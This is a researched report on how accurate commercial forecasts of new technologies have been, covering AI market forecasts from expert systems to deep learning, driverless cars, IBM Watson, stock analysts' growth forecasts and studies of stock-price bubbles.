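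On that account, the revolution in cancer drugs did happen, but late. But the researchers fitted the delay to drugs that had already appeared, which is much easier than naming a date in advance. Many of the early promises had no date, so nobody can calculate a timing error for them. According to Pisano, most venture capitalists look about three years ahead, while the public biotechnology companies as a group took more than two decades to make any profit.

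## Forecasts of artificial intelligence before 2022

Before 2022, market researchers forecast AI sales in two waves, both for products much narrower than advanced AI. The forecasts from the 1980s covered expert systems and were too high by factors of about two to thirty. Those made after 2016 covered software based on deep learning. The boldest of these were either about three times too high or less than half of actual sales, depending on which software counts as AI.

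### Expert systems

An expert system is a program that applies a specialist's knowledge, stored as facts and if-then rules, to the details of a case. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), a thesis on the AI companies of the 1980s, gives the example of a financial planner who enters a client's salary, wealth and attitude to risk and gets back a list of investments. MYCIN, which Stanford University researchers built in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics about as accurately as a physician. Some companies sold finished systems for one task, and others sold "shells", which could reason with rules that the customer had to supply. Many of these products needed Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run Lisp, a programming language that few businesses used.

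In 1983 the research firm International Resource Development (IRD) expected revenue from all AI hardware, software and services to grow from $70 million that year to $8 billion in ten years, according to a magazine notice reprinted in Laws's *IRD Report* (1983). That meant growth of 61% a year. The US Commerce Department's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* put the world market at about $900 million in 1993, which gives an outcome ratio of 0.11.

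Even that ratio makes IRD's forecast look more accurate than it was, because the department's figure included systems that companies and government agencies built for themselves. Vendors' sales were only about a third of the market, or roughly $300 million, and counting only those lowers the ratio to 0.04. The department may have left out some hardware that IRD counted, but by 1993 cheap general-purpose computers had replaced Lisp machines for most work, so hardware sales could hardly have made up the difference.

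A more careful report, the research firm INPUT's *Information Services Markets Artificial Intelligence 1985-1990* (1985), forecast that AI software and services would grow from $65 million in 1984 to $885 million in 1990. The 1990 total included $133 million for turnkey systems, usually meaning software sold with the computer it runs on, so hardware was at most 15% of the forecast. More than half of the total was for professional services, mainly building systems for customers.

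Forecasts rose sharply the next year. According to Phillips, projections made in 1986 for the 1990 market ranged from $2 billion (the magazine Financial World) to $12 billion (the consultancy Arthur D. Little). Actual revenue was around $400 million. Phillips doesn't say whether any of these three figures includes hardware.

| Forecast | Made | Hardware included? | Outcome | Outcome ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
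| $8 billion worldwide in 1993 (IRD) | 1983 | Yes | About $900 million; about $300 million from vendors | 0.11; 0.04 |
| $885 million in 1990 (INPUT) | 1985 | Only in turnkey systems | About $400 million | 0.45 |
| $2 billion in 1990 (Financial World) | 1986 | Unclear | About $400 million | 0.2 |
| $12 billion in 1990 (Arthur D. Little) | 1986 | Unclear | About $400 million | 0.03 |
| Over $800 million in four European countries in 1991 (INPUT) | 1986 | No | Under $300 million in 1993 | Under 0.4 |

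The figure of $400 million is rough. Phillips warns that reputable magazines published very different numbers for the same year. According to a standard AI textbook, which Muehlhauser (2016) quotes, the industry had reached "billions of dollars" by 1988. Financial World's forecast may have been about right by that measure, but the textbook also counts robots, vision systems and special hardware. The Commerce Department found that vendors' revenue more than doubled between 1988 and 1993, to only about $300 million, so the textbook's figure must cover a much wider industry.

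INPUT's forecast was too high by a factor of about two, but its proportional error was smaller than that of the simple rules. INPUT expected sales to grow by 77% in 1985, to $115 million. Growth at that rate until 1990 would have produced a market of $2 billion, which is five times too high. No growth would have left the market at $115 million, which is about three and a half times too low.

INPUT's European forecast was less accurate. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1986), INPUT predicted that sales of AI software and services in France, Italy, Britain and West Germany would rise from nearly $80 million in 1986 to over $800 million in 1991. In 1993, the market in the whole world outside North America was only about $300 million, even counting Japan and systems that companies built for themselves.

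### Why AI sold so poorly

INPUT had already identified many of the problems that held the market back. In its 1985 report, it said that customers were confused about what AI was, that trained staff were scarce, and that a company might have to pay $80,000 for software and another $30,000 for each workstation. For its European report, INPUT interviewed 127 users and 52 vendors. Many users saw no serious use for AI in their organisations or thought that ordinary computer systems mattered more.

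INPUT still forecast very fast growth, partly because IBM, other large computer makers and several governments were investing in AI. INPUT argued that either the technology had a serious commercial future or all these organisations had "got it wrong and wasted a lot of money". But computer makers invest because they expect demand, so their investment was not independent evidence that demand would come.

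Phillips describes several firms that ran into the problems INPUT had listed. Palladian, founded in 1984, offered a $95,000 program that advised managers on capital spending and a $136,000 program for planning factory operations. Its investors put in more than $20 million, but its yearly revenue probably never exceeded about $3 million. In 1987 Palladian sold the factory program to a rival, Carnegie Group, for $30,000. By 1990 the program ran on an ordinary PC and cost $4,000, about 3% of its original price.

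Vendors also found that each new customer needed months of expert help, because somebody had to interview specialists and turn their knowledge into rules. They had hoped to sell the same program many times at almost no extra cost, but ended up working as consultants. INPUT had predicted the demand for services but not how little profit they would bring. According to the Commerce Department, four large publicly traded AI vendors lost $106 million on revenue of $473 million from 1988 to 1993.

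Meanwhile, the use of AI spread widely. The department estimated that 70% to 80% of the 500 largest American companies were using it to some degree by 1993. According to the textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, one program that configured computer orders for the manufacturer DEC was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. That is a tenth of Phillips's figure for the whole industry's revenue in 1990, but DEC's savings were not part of any vendor's sales. A forecaster in 1983 could have been right that most large companies would be using AI within ten years and still have been wrong about revenue by a factor of nine.

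### The argument from AI winters

The slump that followed became known as an "AI winter". Researchers had introduced the term in 1984, when the boom was near its peak, to warn each other about inflated expectations. Sceptics now cite such winters to argue that the latest promises of advanced AI will probably fail too, because the field promised human-level machines in the 1960s and again in the 1980s and failed both times.

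The history doesn't support the second example. Muehlhauser, who studied old AI predictions for Open Philanthropy, concluded that the 1980s boom was mainly about narrow, commercially useful products. A collection of published predictions of human-level AI contained only three from 1971 to 1992. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power and had little to do with expert systems. Even the excited press coverage was often cautious on closer reading. A 1982 Fortune article opened by comparing intelligent computers to the Industrial Revolution, but most of it described how hard it was to get simple programs to work.

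Muehlhauser calls the evidence mixed, and some projects of the time were more ambitious. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and the American and British governments responded with their own programmes. But few people seem to have predicted human-level AI within a few years.

If Muehlhauser is right, the argument from AI winters loses one of its two main cases. The remaining case is the optimism of 1956 to 1973, which came from researchers rather than from firms selling forecasts. The 1980s forecasts belong in a different reference class, with forecasts about the picture telephone and online marketplaces. They are a good reason to doubt a forecast of AI revenue but very weak evidence about when human-level AI will arrive.

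By 1988 entrepreneurs had moved on to neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following rules written by experts. The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks noted in his magazine column *AI* that neural networks had rarely achieved anything outside a computer simulation, although people were already writing business plans for them (Brooks 1988). The Commerce Department expected them to grow quickly over the next decade and perhaps overtake expert systems. Neural networks did overtake expert systems, but they took much longer than a decade to achieve great commercial success.

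### The deep learning boom

In the 2010s, researchers made deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, work well on images and speech, and market research firms began to forecast its sales. One firm, Tractica, repeatedly forecast sales for 2025, and comparing those forecasts shows how its view changed.

Tractica's *Artificial Intelligence Revenue to Reach $36.8B by 2025* (2016) covered software, hardware and services. Its later press releases were about software revenue, although Tractica treated them as updates of the same forecast. Tractica's *Artificial Intelligence Software Market to Reach $118.6 Billion in Annual Worldwide Revenue* (2019) gave a figure for 2025 that was more than three times the 2016 figure. The forecast for 2025 peaked at $126 billion in January 2020. Tractica's successor, Omdia, cut it after the pandemic began, in *Global AI Software Market Set to Rise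 Sixfold* (2020).

The table scores each forecast against two Gartner figures for 2025. In a July press release, Gartner (2026) put spending on AI models and platforms, meaning the models themselves and the tools developers use to build with them, at $39.3 billion. In May, Gartner (2026) had published a much broader count, which put "AI software" alone at $282.9 billion and listed models and platforms separately.

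| Forecast | Starting figure | Forecast for 2025 | Implied growth a year | Outcome ratio, narrow measure | Outcome ratio, broad measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tractica, August 2016 | $0.6 billion (2016) | $36.8 billion | 57% | 1.07 | 7.7 |
| Tractica, May 2017 | $1.4 billion (2016) | $59.8 billion | 52% | 0.66 | 4.7 |
| Tractica, December 2017 | $3.2 billion (2016) | $89.8 billion | 45% | 0.44 | 3.2 |
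| Tractica, 2018 | $8.1 billion (2018) | $105.8 billion | 44% | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| Tractica, April 2019 | $9.5 billion (2018) | $118.6 billion | 43% | 0.33 | 2.4 |
| Tractica, January 2020 | $10.1 billion (2018) | $126.0 billion | 43% | 0.31 | 2.2 |
| Omdia, July 2020 | $16.4 billion (2019) | $98.8 billion | 35% | 0.40 | 2.9 |

Tractica's definition probably fell between the two measures. Tractica built its forecasts by adding up hundreds of uses of AI in industries such as advertising, telecommunications and health care, which is a much wider scope than models and developers' tools. But Gartner's broad measure may include a great deal of software that Tractica would have left out. In September 2025, Gartner (2025) expected spending on AI application and infrastructure software to rise from $141 billion to $298 billion in a year. Some of that growth was probably ordinary software whose makers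 had added AI features. Gartner gave the integration of AI into products such as phones and PCs as a major reason for the growth in total AI spending.

It is therefore impossible to say whether Tractica's 2019 forecast was too high or too low. Its outcome ratio is between 0.33 and 2.4, because estimates of the outcome differ in what they count. The definition matters even more for the 2016 forecast, which included hardware and services. Gartner's total for AI spending in 2025, including servers and devices, was $1.76 trillion, 48 times that forecast.

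Tractica said it was raising its forecasts because companies were adopting AI faster than expected and because it had found more uses for the technology. But the growth rate it predicted fell with almost every revision, while its estimate of the existing market rose. Between August 2016 and December 2017, Tractica's figure for AI revenue in 2016 grew fivefold, from $644 million to $3.2 billion. Since 2016 was already over by the time of the later figure, most of that increase must have come from counting differently or finding sales it had missed. The forecasts rose mainly because Tractica had revised its estimate of past revenue, but a client who saw only the headlines would have thought it had become more optimistic about the future.

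This also makes the 2016 forecast's near-perfect score on the narrow measure look like luck. Tractica soon raised its starting figure fivefold and lowered its growth rate, which had opposite effects on the forecast. With the later starting figure and the original growth rate, it would have forecast $183 billion.

### Forrester's low forecast

Forrester's *Artificial Intelligence Software Growth Will Fall Below Current Investor Projections* (December 2020) forecast $37 billion of AI software revenue in 2025 and reported that investors expected $150 billion to $200 billion. The outcome ratio is 1.06 on the narrow measure and 7.6 on the broad one.

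Forrester's reasons resembled those found in histories of expert systems. *Sizing The AI Software Market* explains that most software companies were adding AI functions without charging for them, and that the systems businesses built for their own use produced no market revenue. Forrester excluded hardware and consulting, and thought investors were counting products that had little to do with AI.

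The match with the narrow measure is still partly a coincidence. Forrester's forecast included some finished applications, such as specialised medical software, that Gartner's $39.3 billion leaves out. Generative models, which produce text, images or computer code, accounted for $13 billion, a third of Gartner's total, but had hardly any sales in 2020. Forrester had expected the strongest growth in development platforms and in tools for computer vision and virtual assistants. Without generative models, the narrow measure would have been $26.3 billion and the outcome ratio 0.71.

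Investors' forecasts appear far too high on the narrow measure, with an outcome ratio of 0.2 to 0.26, and too low on the broad one, with a ratio of 1.4 to 1.9. Forrester's objection to their definition was reasonable, but an investor who owned shares in companies selling software with AI features would have cared more about the broad market.

### The $1.2 trillion forecast

In 2016 Forrester published a much larger figure, $1.2 trillion for 2020. Jeffrey Funk, a technology consultant and former professor, has criticised it as an AI forecast that missed by a wide margin. It would have been far too high as a forecast of the AI market, since it is about 73 times the $16.4 billion that Omdia estimated for AI software revenue in 2019.

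But Forrester's *Insights-Driven Businesses Will Take $1.2 Trillion A Year By 2020* forecast the total revenue of 40 public companies and a large number of startups that based their decisions on data. Forrester expected this revenue to grow from $333 billion in 2015. It included sales of books, advertisements and plane tickets, because Forrester's examples of these businesses were Amazon, Google, Facebook, Netflix, Alaska Airlines and The Washington Post, among others, according to its *You're Not An Insights-Driven Business*.

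Forrester did not publish the full list of companies in these announcements, but its forecast can be partly checked against the four large internet firms. The combined revenue of Amazon, Google's parent company, Facebook and Netflix grew from about $207 billion in 2015 to $680 billion in 2020, according to their annual reports. This is 27% a year, the rate Forrester forecast for its public companies. If Forrester counted all four in full and the rest of its group did not grow, the total in 2020 would have been about $806 billion, an outcome ratio of 0.67. The real ratio was probably higher. As Forrester worded it, the forecast was fairly good.

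Forrester contributed to the confusion. It first said that the firms in its forecast would take much of the $1.2 trillion from less capable competitors. In its predictions for 2017, it said these firms would "steal" the whole $1.2 trillion a year from their peers, CIO New Zealand reported. The same predictions included a tripling of investment in AI, so a hurried reader could easily have mistaken the $1.2 trillion for an AI forecast too.

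Funk had a stronger case against consultancies' estimates of AI's effect on the whole economy, such as PwC's forecast for 2030. *AI and Economic Productivity* (Funk, 2019) found that McKinsey had based many of its estimates on the claims of startups and other AI companies. McKinsey expected AI to make energy use 10% more efficient in Britain and elsewhere, partly because the AI company DeepMind said it had cut the cooling bill of a Google data centre by 40%. Three years after DeepMind's claim, Funk could find no evidence of important gains at other data centres. McKinsey had also relied on claims by Nest, a maker of smart thermostats. The British government has since cut its estimate of how much a smart meter saves a household each year, from £26 to £11.

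Funk then examined 40 of the best-funded American AI startups and doubted that any of them would give the economy a big boost over the next decade. He thought OpenAI's mission was so vague that the company would probably need many more years to develop specific useful products. OpenAI released ChatGPT three years later. Funk's reasons for distrusting the consultancies were good, but they did not improve his forecast for OpenAI.

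### Driverless cars

Carmakers gave dates for driverless cars, and dates are easier to score than revenue forecasts. In August 2016 Ford said it would have a car without a steering wheel or pedals in commercial ride services in 2021. In late 2017 General Motors said it would launch driverless taxis on a large scale in 2019. Other car executives made similar predictions, which Brooks later collected in a yearly scorecard, according to Cognitive World's *The Future of Self-Driving Cars and Robotaxis*.

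General Motors postponed the launch of its driverless taxi service in July 2019. Funk reported that by the end of that year, executives at Ford, General Motors and Mercedes-Benz were pessimistic about seeing large numbers of driverless cars on the streets soon, although the industry had already spent $35 billion on research. Ford's self-driving venture closed in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding its taxi business at the end of 2024. Both forecasts failed, since neither company ever launched the promised service.

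But Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020 and has since expanded to several other American cities. A 2016 prediction that at least one company would run such a service by 2021 would have been right. The carmakers were nearly right about the date for a small version of the technology, but wrong about its scale and who would build it. Gartner made a similar mistake about Windows Phone.

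In 2019, Funk thought it a bad sign that only one of his 40 startups, Zoox, was developing driverless passenger cars. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, Brooks (2026) thinks only Waymo and Zoox, which Amazon now owns, will determine whether driverless cars succeed in the United States.

By a strict standard, even Waymo's service might not count as a success for the forecasters. Brooks says the industry relies on partial self-driving and remote human supervision, and he considers the rate of human intervention the key measure of progress. He also doubts that the business will be profitable at scale. If remote staff have to help often, a company still pays part of the labour cost that driverless cars were supposed to remove.

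### IBM's Watson

IBM's Watson, a question-answering system, beat two champions of the television quiz Jeopardy! in 2011. In January 2014 The Wall Street Journal reported that IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, hoped Watson would bring in $10 billion a year within ten years. IBM made medicine one of Watson's main markets, but Funk notes that it disappointed there, and in 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its Watson health business. IBM did not report Watson's revenue separately and used the name for many products, so there is no reliable outcome ratio.

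Forecasters had made a similar mistake about medicine before. In 1983 IRD expected biomedical uses of AI to be among the fastest-growing parts of the market and to become widespread in about five years. It also suggested that better diagnosis might eventually leave hospitals half-empty. MYCIN's good results made such hopes reasonable, as Watson's quiz victory did later, but neither test measured how much work it would take to fit a program into a hospital or whether the hospital would pay for it. The physician Robert Wachter, whom Funk cites, argues that computers are much harder to apply in health care than in other industries.

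## Stock analysts' growth forecasts and the prices investors paid

Stock analysts forecast the profits of thousands of companies every year, and commercial databases record all these forecasts. Researchers can therefore measure the accuracy of whole sets of forecasts, as they can with drug sales, rather than only the memorable ones.

Analysts' forecasts are an imperfect measure of how well people predict technological disruption, because they concern firms rather than technologies. A firm can disappoint because a rival sold the same technology for less, and many firms in the databases sell nothing new. But the databases are large enough to show what usually happens when analysts expect a company to grow very fast.

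The most useful figure is the long-term growth forecast, which is the yearly rise in operating profit that an analyst expects over a company's next full business cycle, or three to five years. Standard market research forecasts cover a similar period.

### The companies with the highest forecasts

In 1996 the economist Rafael La Porta ranked American shares by analysts' long-term growth forecasts. From 1982 to 1991, the shares with the highest forecasts earned about 20 percentage points a year less than those with the lowest. La Porta and three colleagues later repeated the test with two more decades of data in *Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2019). Each December from 1981 to 2015, they sorted companies by forecast growth into ten groups, with an average of 236 companies in each.

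| | Lowest tenth of forecasts | Highest tenth of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast growth in profit per share | 4% a year | 38% a year |
| Years since the shares began trading | 27.5 | 6.8 |
| Companies making a loss | 12% | 31% |
| Companies still listed five years later | 70% | 60% |
| Return on the shares in the next year | 15% | 3% |

At these average returns, $100 kept in the lowest group for ten years, and moved each December into the new lowest group, would have grown to about $405 before trading costs, compared with $134 in the highest group.

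The forecasts for the highest group were far too high. Profits in that group averaged $0.16 a share when analysts made their forecasts, and the forecasts implied $0.70 three years later. The companies earned $0.21, an outcome ratio of 0.3. Compounding the group's average forecast of 38% a year gives a lower target of $0.42, which is still twice what the companies earned. Their profits grew by about 9% a year, which would have been a good result for a company expected to grow at an ordinary rate.

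Risk doesn't explain the low returns in any simple way. Shares in the highest group rose and fell more with the market than those in the lowest, and did worse in downturns, so investors should have demanded a higher return from them. But the difference in returns is no longer statistically significant when Bordalo and colleagues control for companies' profitability, so some of it may reflect a broader tendency for shares in profitable companies to do well. They don't regard such controls as a proper adjustment for risk.

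### Why analysts expected too much

Analysts seem to have relied heavily on recent growth. In the three years before the ranking, profits per share rose by 56% in the group with the highest forecasts and fell by 8% in the group with the lowest. Afterwards, growth slowed in the highest group and profits recovered in the lowest.

Bordalo and colleagues explain the error with an idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. People tend to overestimate the chance of an outcome that has become more likely, even if it is still rare. A run of good results raises the chance that a young company is the next Google, so analysts are right to revise their forecasts upwards, but they revise them too far.

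The effect can be large. Suppose that 1% of young companies become Googles, but 5% of those with excellent recent results do. In the researchers' formula, people multiply the true probability of each outcome by the ratio of its probability after the news to its probability before, with that ratio raised to a power θ, and then rescale the results to add up to 100%. If θ is zero, they correctly estimate 5%. If θ is one, the weight on becoming a Google is 5% × (5/1), or 0.25, and the weight on not becoming one is 95% × (95/99), or about 0.91. People therefore perceive the chance as 0.25/(0.25 + 0.91), or about 22%.

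If a company's profits beat expectations by 10% and three-tenths of such a surprise usually lasts, an analyst should raise the estimate of the company's lasting earning power by 3%. An analyst with θ equal to one would raise it by 6%. When the researchers fitted the model to the data, they found that analysts reacted about twice as strongly as the news justified, which is close to a θ of one.

In *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates*, Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok found past growth to be an even weaker guide, because long-term profit growth persisted no more than chance would predict. If growth were pure luck, one company in 32 would still beat the median five years in a row, so about 60 out of 2,000 would look like proven growth companies. Chan and colleagues also found that analysts' forecasts were too optimistic and added little predictive power.

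That can be consistent with the finding that future Googles are concentrated among the companies with the highest forecasts, if the same group also contains many failures. Nearly a third of the group's companies were already losing money. An analyst could be right that the group included a future giant and still have little idea which company it was.

Analysts also expected too much of the companies they liked least, though by a smaller margin. Researchers usually blame this general optimism on conflicts of interest at the analysts' employers. But investors seem to have shared at least some of it. In the years after the ranking, shares in the highest group did poorly around the days when the companies announced profits. If investors had already allowed for the analysts' optimism, ordinary results would not have disappointed them. The same four economists have since argued that shares with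 high prices relative to company assets also earn low returns because the companies' profits grow less than analysts expect.

### Forecasts for the whole market

Analysts' errors about individual companies did not cancel out across the market. McKinsey's *Equity analysts* (2010) compared forecasts for the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, with actual profits over 25 years. Analysts expected profits to grow by 10% to 12% a year, but actual growth was 6%. Growth exceeded the forecasts only twice, both times during a recovery from recession.

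McKinsey calls the forecasts almost 100% too high on average. That is true of the growth rates, but the error in profits was smaller. Over five years, the forecast growth of 11% a year would multiply profits by 1.69, and the actual growth of 6% would multiply them by 1.34. Forecast profits would therefore be 26% too high, an outcome ratio of 0.79. This error is small compared with those for the fastest-growing companies or for many new technologies, but it is still a poor result for a group of large, established companies, whose combined profits cannot outgrow the economy for long. It would probably have been more accurate to assume that profits would grow as fast as the economy.

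An older study shows why averaging many analysts' forecasts didn't solve the problem. Cragg and Malkiel (1982), in *Consensus, Accuracy, and Completeness of the Earnings Growth Forecasts*, examined five-year growth forecasts that nine forecasters made between 1961 and 1965. The average correlation between two forecasters was about 0.75, so one forecaster's figures explained only about half of the variation in another's. The correlation between a forecaster's figures and its own from the previous year was higher, usually above 0.9. The forecasters' revisions between 1964 and 1965 had little in common.

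A consensus estimate can average out these private differences but not optimism that all the analysts share, which McKinsey's figures suggest was considerable.

Investors were usually less optimistic than analysts. In most years, share prices were about 25% lower relative to profits than analysts' forecasts would have justified. The exception, according to McKinsey, was the boom of 1999 to 2001, so investors failed to discount the forecasts just when they were valuing a new technology. Even in other years, investors may have discounted analysts' optimism about the market as a whole but not their extra optimism about the fastest-growing companies.

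### Internet firms that beat their forecasts

Analysts made the opposite error about internet firms' revenue. Their forecasts from 1998 to 2000 were almost always too low, according to Wong, Trueman and Zhang (2001). *Top Line and Bottom Line Forecasts* (Bagnoli, Kallapur and Watts, 2001) also found that analysts tended to underestimate both the revenue and the profits of internet firms.

Analysts missed information in past revenue growth that would have improved their forecasts for portals, which directed people to other websites, and for sites that offered content or online communities. Past revenue growth would not have improved their forecasts for online retailers. Estimates of growth in web traffic added little to the forecasts for either group, although perfect knowledge of future traffic would have helped. Better measurement of traffic might therefore have reduced the error.

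These results are consistent with the evidence of excessive optimism, because they concern a different kind of forecast. Bagnoli and colleagues studied the forecasts that investors compare with a company's announced results, which usually cover the latest quarter or year. Long-term growth forecasts cover several years and concern profits, which can disappoint even when revenue grows quickly. But an investor who saw a firm beat analysts' revenue forecasts quarter after quarter could easily have concluded that analysts were also too cautious about its long-term growth.

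Market researchers had made a similar pair of errors about online shopping. eMarketer's forecast for 1999 was too low and Forrester's for 2004 was too high, the reverse of Amara's law, which says that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run.

### The forecast in a share price

The forecast implied by a share price is easier to check when expressed as a rate of revenue growth. McKinsey's *Valuing dot Coms* recommended valuing fast-growing companies by imagining them at maturity and working back to the present. An analyst can also reverse this method, starting with the share price and calculating the growth that would justify it.

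The article's example was Amazon, which was worth $25 billion in mid-November 1999. It had never made a profit and expected to lose at least $300 million that year. Suppose investors wanted a return of 10% a year for ten years, and expected Amazon to keep 5% of its revenue as profit and the market to value it at 20 times its yearly profit in 2009.

- The company would have to be worth $25 billion × 1.10^10, or about $65 billion, in 2009.
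- At 20 times profit, it would need to earn about $3.2 billion a year.
- At a profit margin of 5%, that would require revenue of about $65 billion.

Amazon's revenue in 1999 was $1.64 billion, according to its annual report, so it would have had to grow by 44% a year. In general, the growth rate g that a price implies is

g = [P(1 + r)^n / (M × m × R)]^(1/n) − 1,

where P is the company's value today, r the return that investors want, n the number of years, M the final ratio of value to profit, m the profit margin and R current revenue. The formula ignores dividends and any new shares the company issues. New shares raise the growth that the original buyers need, because they have to split the company's value with more people.

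Amazon's revenue grew 31% a year but still fell short. It reached $24.5 billion in 2009, according to the company's annual report, for an outcome ratio of 0.38. Profit that year was $0.9 billion, for a ratio of 0.28. Revenue passed $65 billion in 2013, four years late, but Amazon was then earning less than $0.3 billion a year.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows.

| Return wanted | Final value as a multiple of profit | Profit margin | Revenue needed in 2009 | Growth needed a year | Outcome ratio |
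|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 20 | 5% | $101 billion | 51% | 0.24 |
| 10% | 20 | 5% | $65 billion | 44% | 0.38 |
| 10% | 40 | 5% | $32 billion | 35% | 0.76 |
| 10% | 20 | 10% | $32 billion | 35% | 0.76 |
| 10% | 40 | 10% | $16 billion | 26% | 1.5 |

An investor who expected high margins and a high final valuation could have paid $25 billion for Amazon while underestimating its revenue. Amazon's profit margin was only 4.2% in 2005, according to strategy+business' *Lessons of the Last Bubble*, so a guess of 10% would have been too high. The final valuation was harder to predict. In late 2009 investors were paying more than 50 times Amazon's yearly profit, so people who had bought at the 1999 price had made money despite the shortfall in profits.

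Amazon is also a flattering example, because it survived and people still remember it. In 1999 investors could not know which online retailers would survive, and Amazon's share price partly reflected the chance that it would fail. eToys, another early online retailer, went bankrupt in 2001. A fair test of investors' forecasts must include all the companies or industries whose share prices rose steeply, whatever happened afterwards.

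### After a steep rise in prices

Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017), in *Bubbles for Fama*, ran such a test on whole industries to check a claim by the economist Eugene Fama, who doubts that anyone can identify bubbles in advance. Fama defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline".

The researchers looked for American industries whose shares had at least doubled in two years and had beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They also required a gain of at least 50% over five years, to exclude recoveries from a slump. They found 40 cases between 1928 and 2012. In 21 of them the industry crashed, which the researchers defined as a fall of 40% or more from a peak within two years of meeting these conditions. They then repeated the test with other thresholds and with industries in other countries.

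| Rise over two years, both in total and relative to the market | Share that crashed, United States | Share that crashed, other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Any or none (base rate) | 14% | 24% |
| At least 50% | 20% | 36% |
| At least 100% | 53% | 50% |
| At least 150% | 80% | 67% |

The more steeply an industry's stocks rose, the more likely they were to crash. A further boom was much less likely. Of the U.S. industries whose stocks had doubled, only 18% beat the return on safe government debt by 40 percentage points over the next two years.

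But a doubling in price was not a reliable signal to sell. The 40 industries earned an average of 7% over the next year and roughly nothing over two years, about the same as the market. The 21 that crashed lost an average of 42% over two years, while the other 19 gained an average of 46%. Health shares more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, then rose by more than 65% a year for another three years.

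Investors who correctly predicted a crash could still lose money by betting on it too early. In the 21 industries that crashed, prices rose another 30% on average before they peaked. German technology shares first met the conditions in March 1998, almost two years before their peak. An investor who bet against them then might have run out of money before the crash.

Greenwood and colleagues also found that a crash was more likely to follow a price rise when prices had become more volatile, when the rise had sped up, when companies had issued many new shares, and when young companies' shares had risen more than those of older ones. These signs also helped to predict low returns. Sales growth did not help to predict which American industries would crash, so strong sales were not a reliable sign that a boom was sound.

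The 40 American cases provide less evidence than their number suggests, because four were overlapping parts of the technology boom of the late 1990s and another four belonged to the boom of 1929. After the researchers allowed for this overlap and for the risk of finding chance patterns when testing many signs, at least five signs still predicted returns. The foreign data support the main result, with 53 crashes in 107 cases, although many of those booms happened in several countries at once.

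### Whether the investors were irrational

Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, built a mathematical model in which stock prices rise and then crash even though investors are rational. A crash therefore doesn't prove that investors were foolish to pay the earlier price.

In the model, a new technology appears and nobody knows how much it will raise productivity. A few small companies try it. If the technology fails, these companies lose money but the wider economy is hardly affected, so investors can protect themselves by owning many different shares. They therefore accept a modest return on the new companies, which makes the shares expensive. If the early results are good, investors expect higher profits and prices rise further.

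As the whole economy becomes likely to adopt the technology, everyone's wealth begins to depend on how well it works. Investors can no longer avoid this risk by owning other shares, so they demand a higher return from all shares, especially those of the new companies, and prices fall even though the technology is succeeding.

A small change in the return that investors demand can have a large effect on the price they pay. If they expect a company to pay out $100 in ten years and want 8% a year, they will pay about $46 today. If they want 12%, they will pay about $32. Even if good news then raises the expected payment to $120, they will pay only about $39 at that 12% return.

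The model also gives a reason to distrust histories of bubbles. With Pástor and Veronesi's settings, a new technology has only about a 2% chance of large-scale adoption. Historians study the few technologies that were widely adopted, and in those cases prices typically rose and then fell. Investors did not know in advance which technologies would succeed, and across all 50,000 simulated technologies, including the failures, they earned the returns they expected.

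The internet boom fits the model in several ways. Shares on the Nasdaq, an American exchange with many technology companies, quadrupled in price between 1996 and March 2000 and lost the whole gain by October 2002. Between 1997 and 2002, their sensitivity to movements in other American shares doubled, as the model predicts. Productivity growth rose from about 1% a year in the 1990s to 2.5% in 2004 and 2005, after the crash. The size of the fall fits less well, because the Nasdaq lost three-quarters of its value, whereas the new companies' market value halves on average in the version of the model designed for the internet.

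Greenwood and colleagues avoid the selection problem that Pástor and Veronesi describe, because they include every industry that met their conditions, regardless of whether it crashed or what became of its technology. Their results support each side in part. Average returns after a steep rise were unremarkable, as rational pricing would predict. The higher chance of a crash could also fit rational pricing, as Greenwood and colleagues acknowledge, because rational investors might push prices up on good news until bad news arrives. But Greenwood and colleagues also found signs that partly predicted the fall, which should be impossible in Pástor and Veronesi's model.

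The analysts' record is harder to explain with the rational account, because a rise in the return investors demand can lower share prices but cannot make profits fall short of forecasts. Over more than three decades, analysts on average overestimated the profits of the most promising companies. The sample included all companies with high forecasts, not just those that later became famous. Investors' behaviour around profit announcements suggests that they made some of the same mistakes.

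The evidence for excessive optimism is therefore strong for individual fast-growing companies but weaker for technology booms as a whole. Pástor and Veronesi may be right that bad forecasts did not cause part of the Nasdaq's fall, and the available data don't show how large that part was.

### Technologies, profits and shareholders

A technology's success doesn't guarantee profits for the companies selling it, and those profits don't guarantee gains for people who buy the companies' shares at the peak. For example, the American railway network grew from about 9,000 miles in 1850 to more than 30,000 in 1860, so forecasts that railways would spread were right. But railway share prices fell by 58% between June 1853 and October 1857, while other shares fell by 34%, according to Pástor and Veronesi. Those figures leave out dividends, so shareholders' losses were somewhat smaller.

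Internet use also spread while many investors in internet companies lost money. Amazon led online retailing, but it made no full-year profit until 2003, and by the end of 2005 it had still lost about $2 billion more than it had earned since its founding, according to strategy+business. An investor who bought the Nasdaq index in March 2000 had lost about three-quarters of their money by October 2002, even though Americans were buying more online every year.

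Most biotech shares lost three-quarters of their value between the mid- and late 1980s, according to the economist Burton Malkiel, whom Pástor and Veronesi quote. An investor who bought biotech shares in 1985, correctly predicting that the firms would one day supply many of the world's new drugs, could have lost most of the investment within five years.

Investors who overpay for a share can earn poor returns even when the company's profits match the forecast. Suppose a share bought at a fair price would return 10% a year for ten years. A buyer who pays twice that price will earn only 2.6% a year. A buyer who pays half the fair price will earn about 18% a year, and can still earn 10% if the company turns out to be worth only half as much as forecast.

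## How commercial forecasts are produced and paid for

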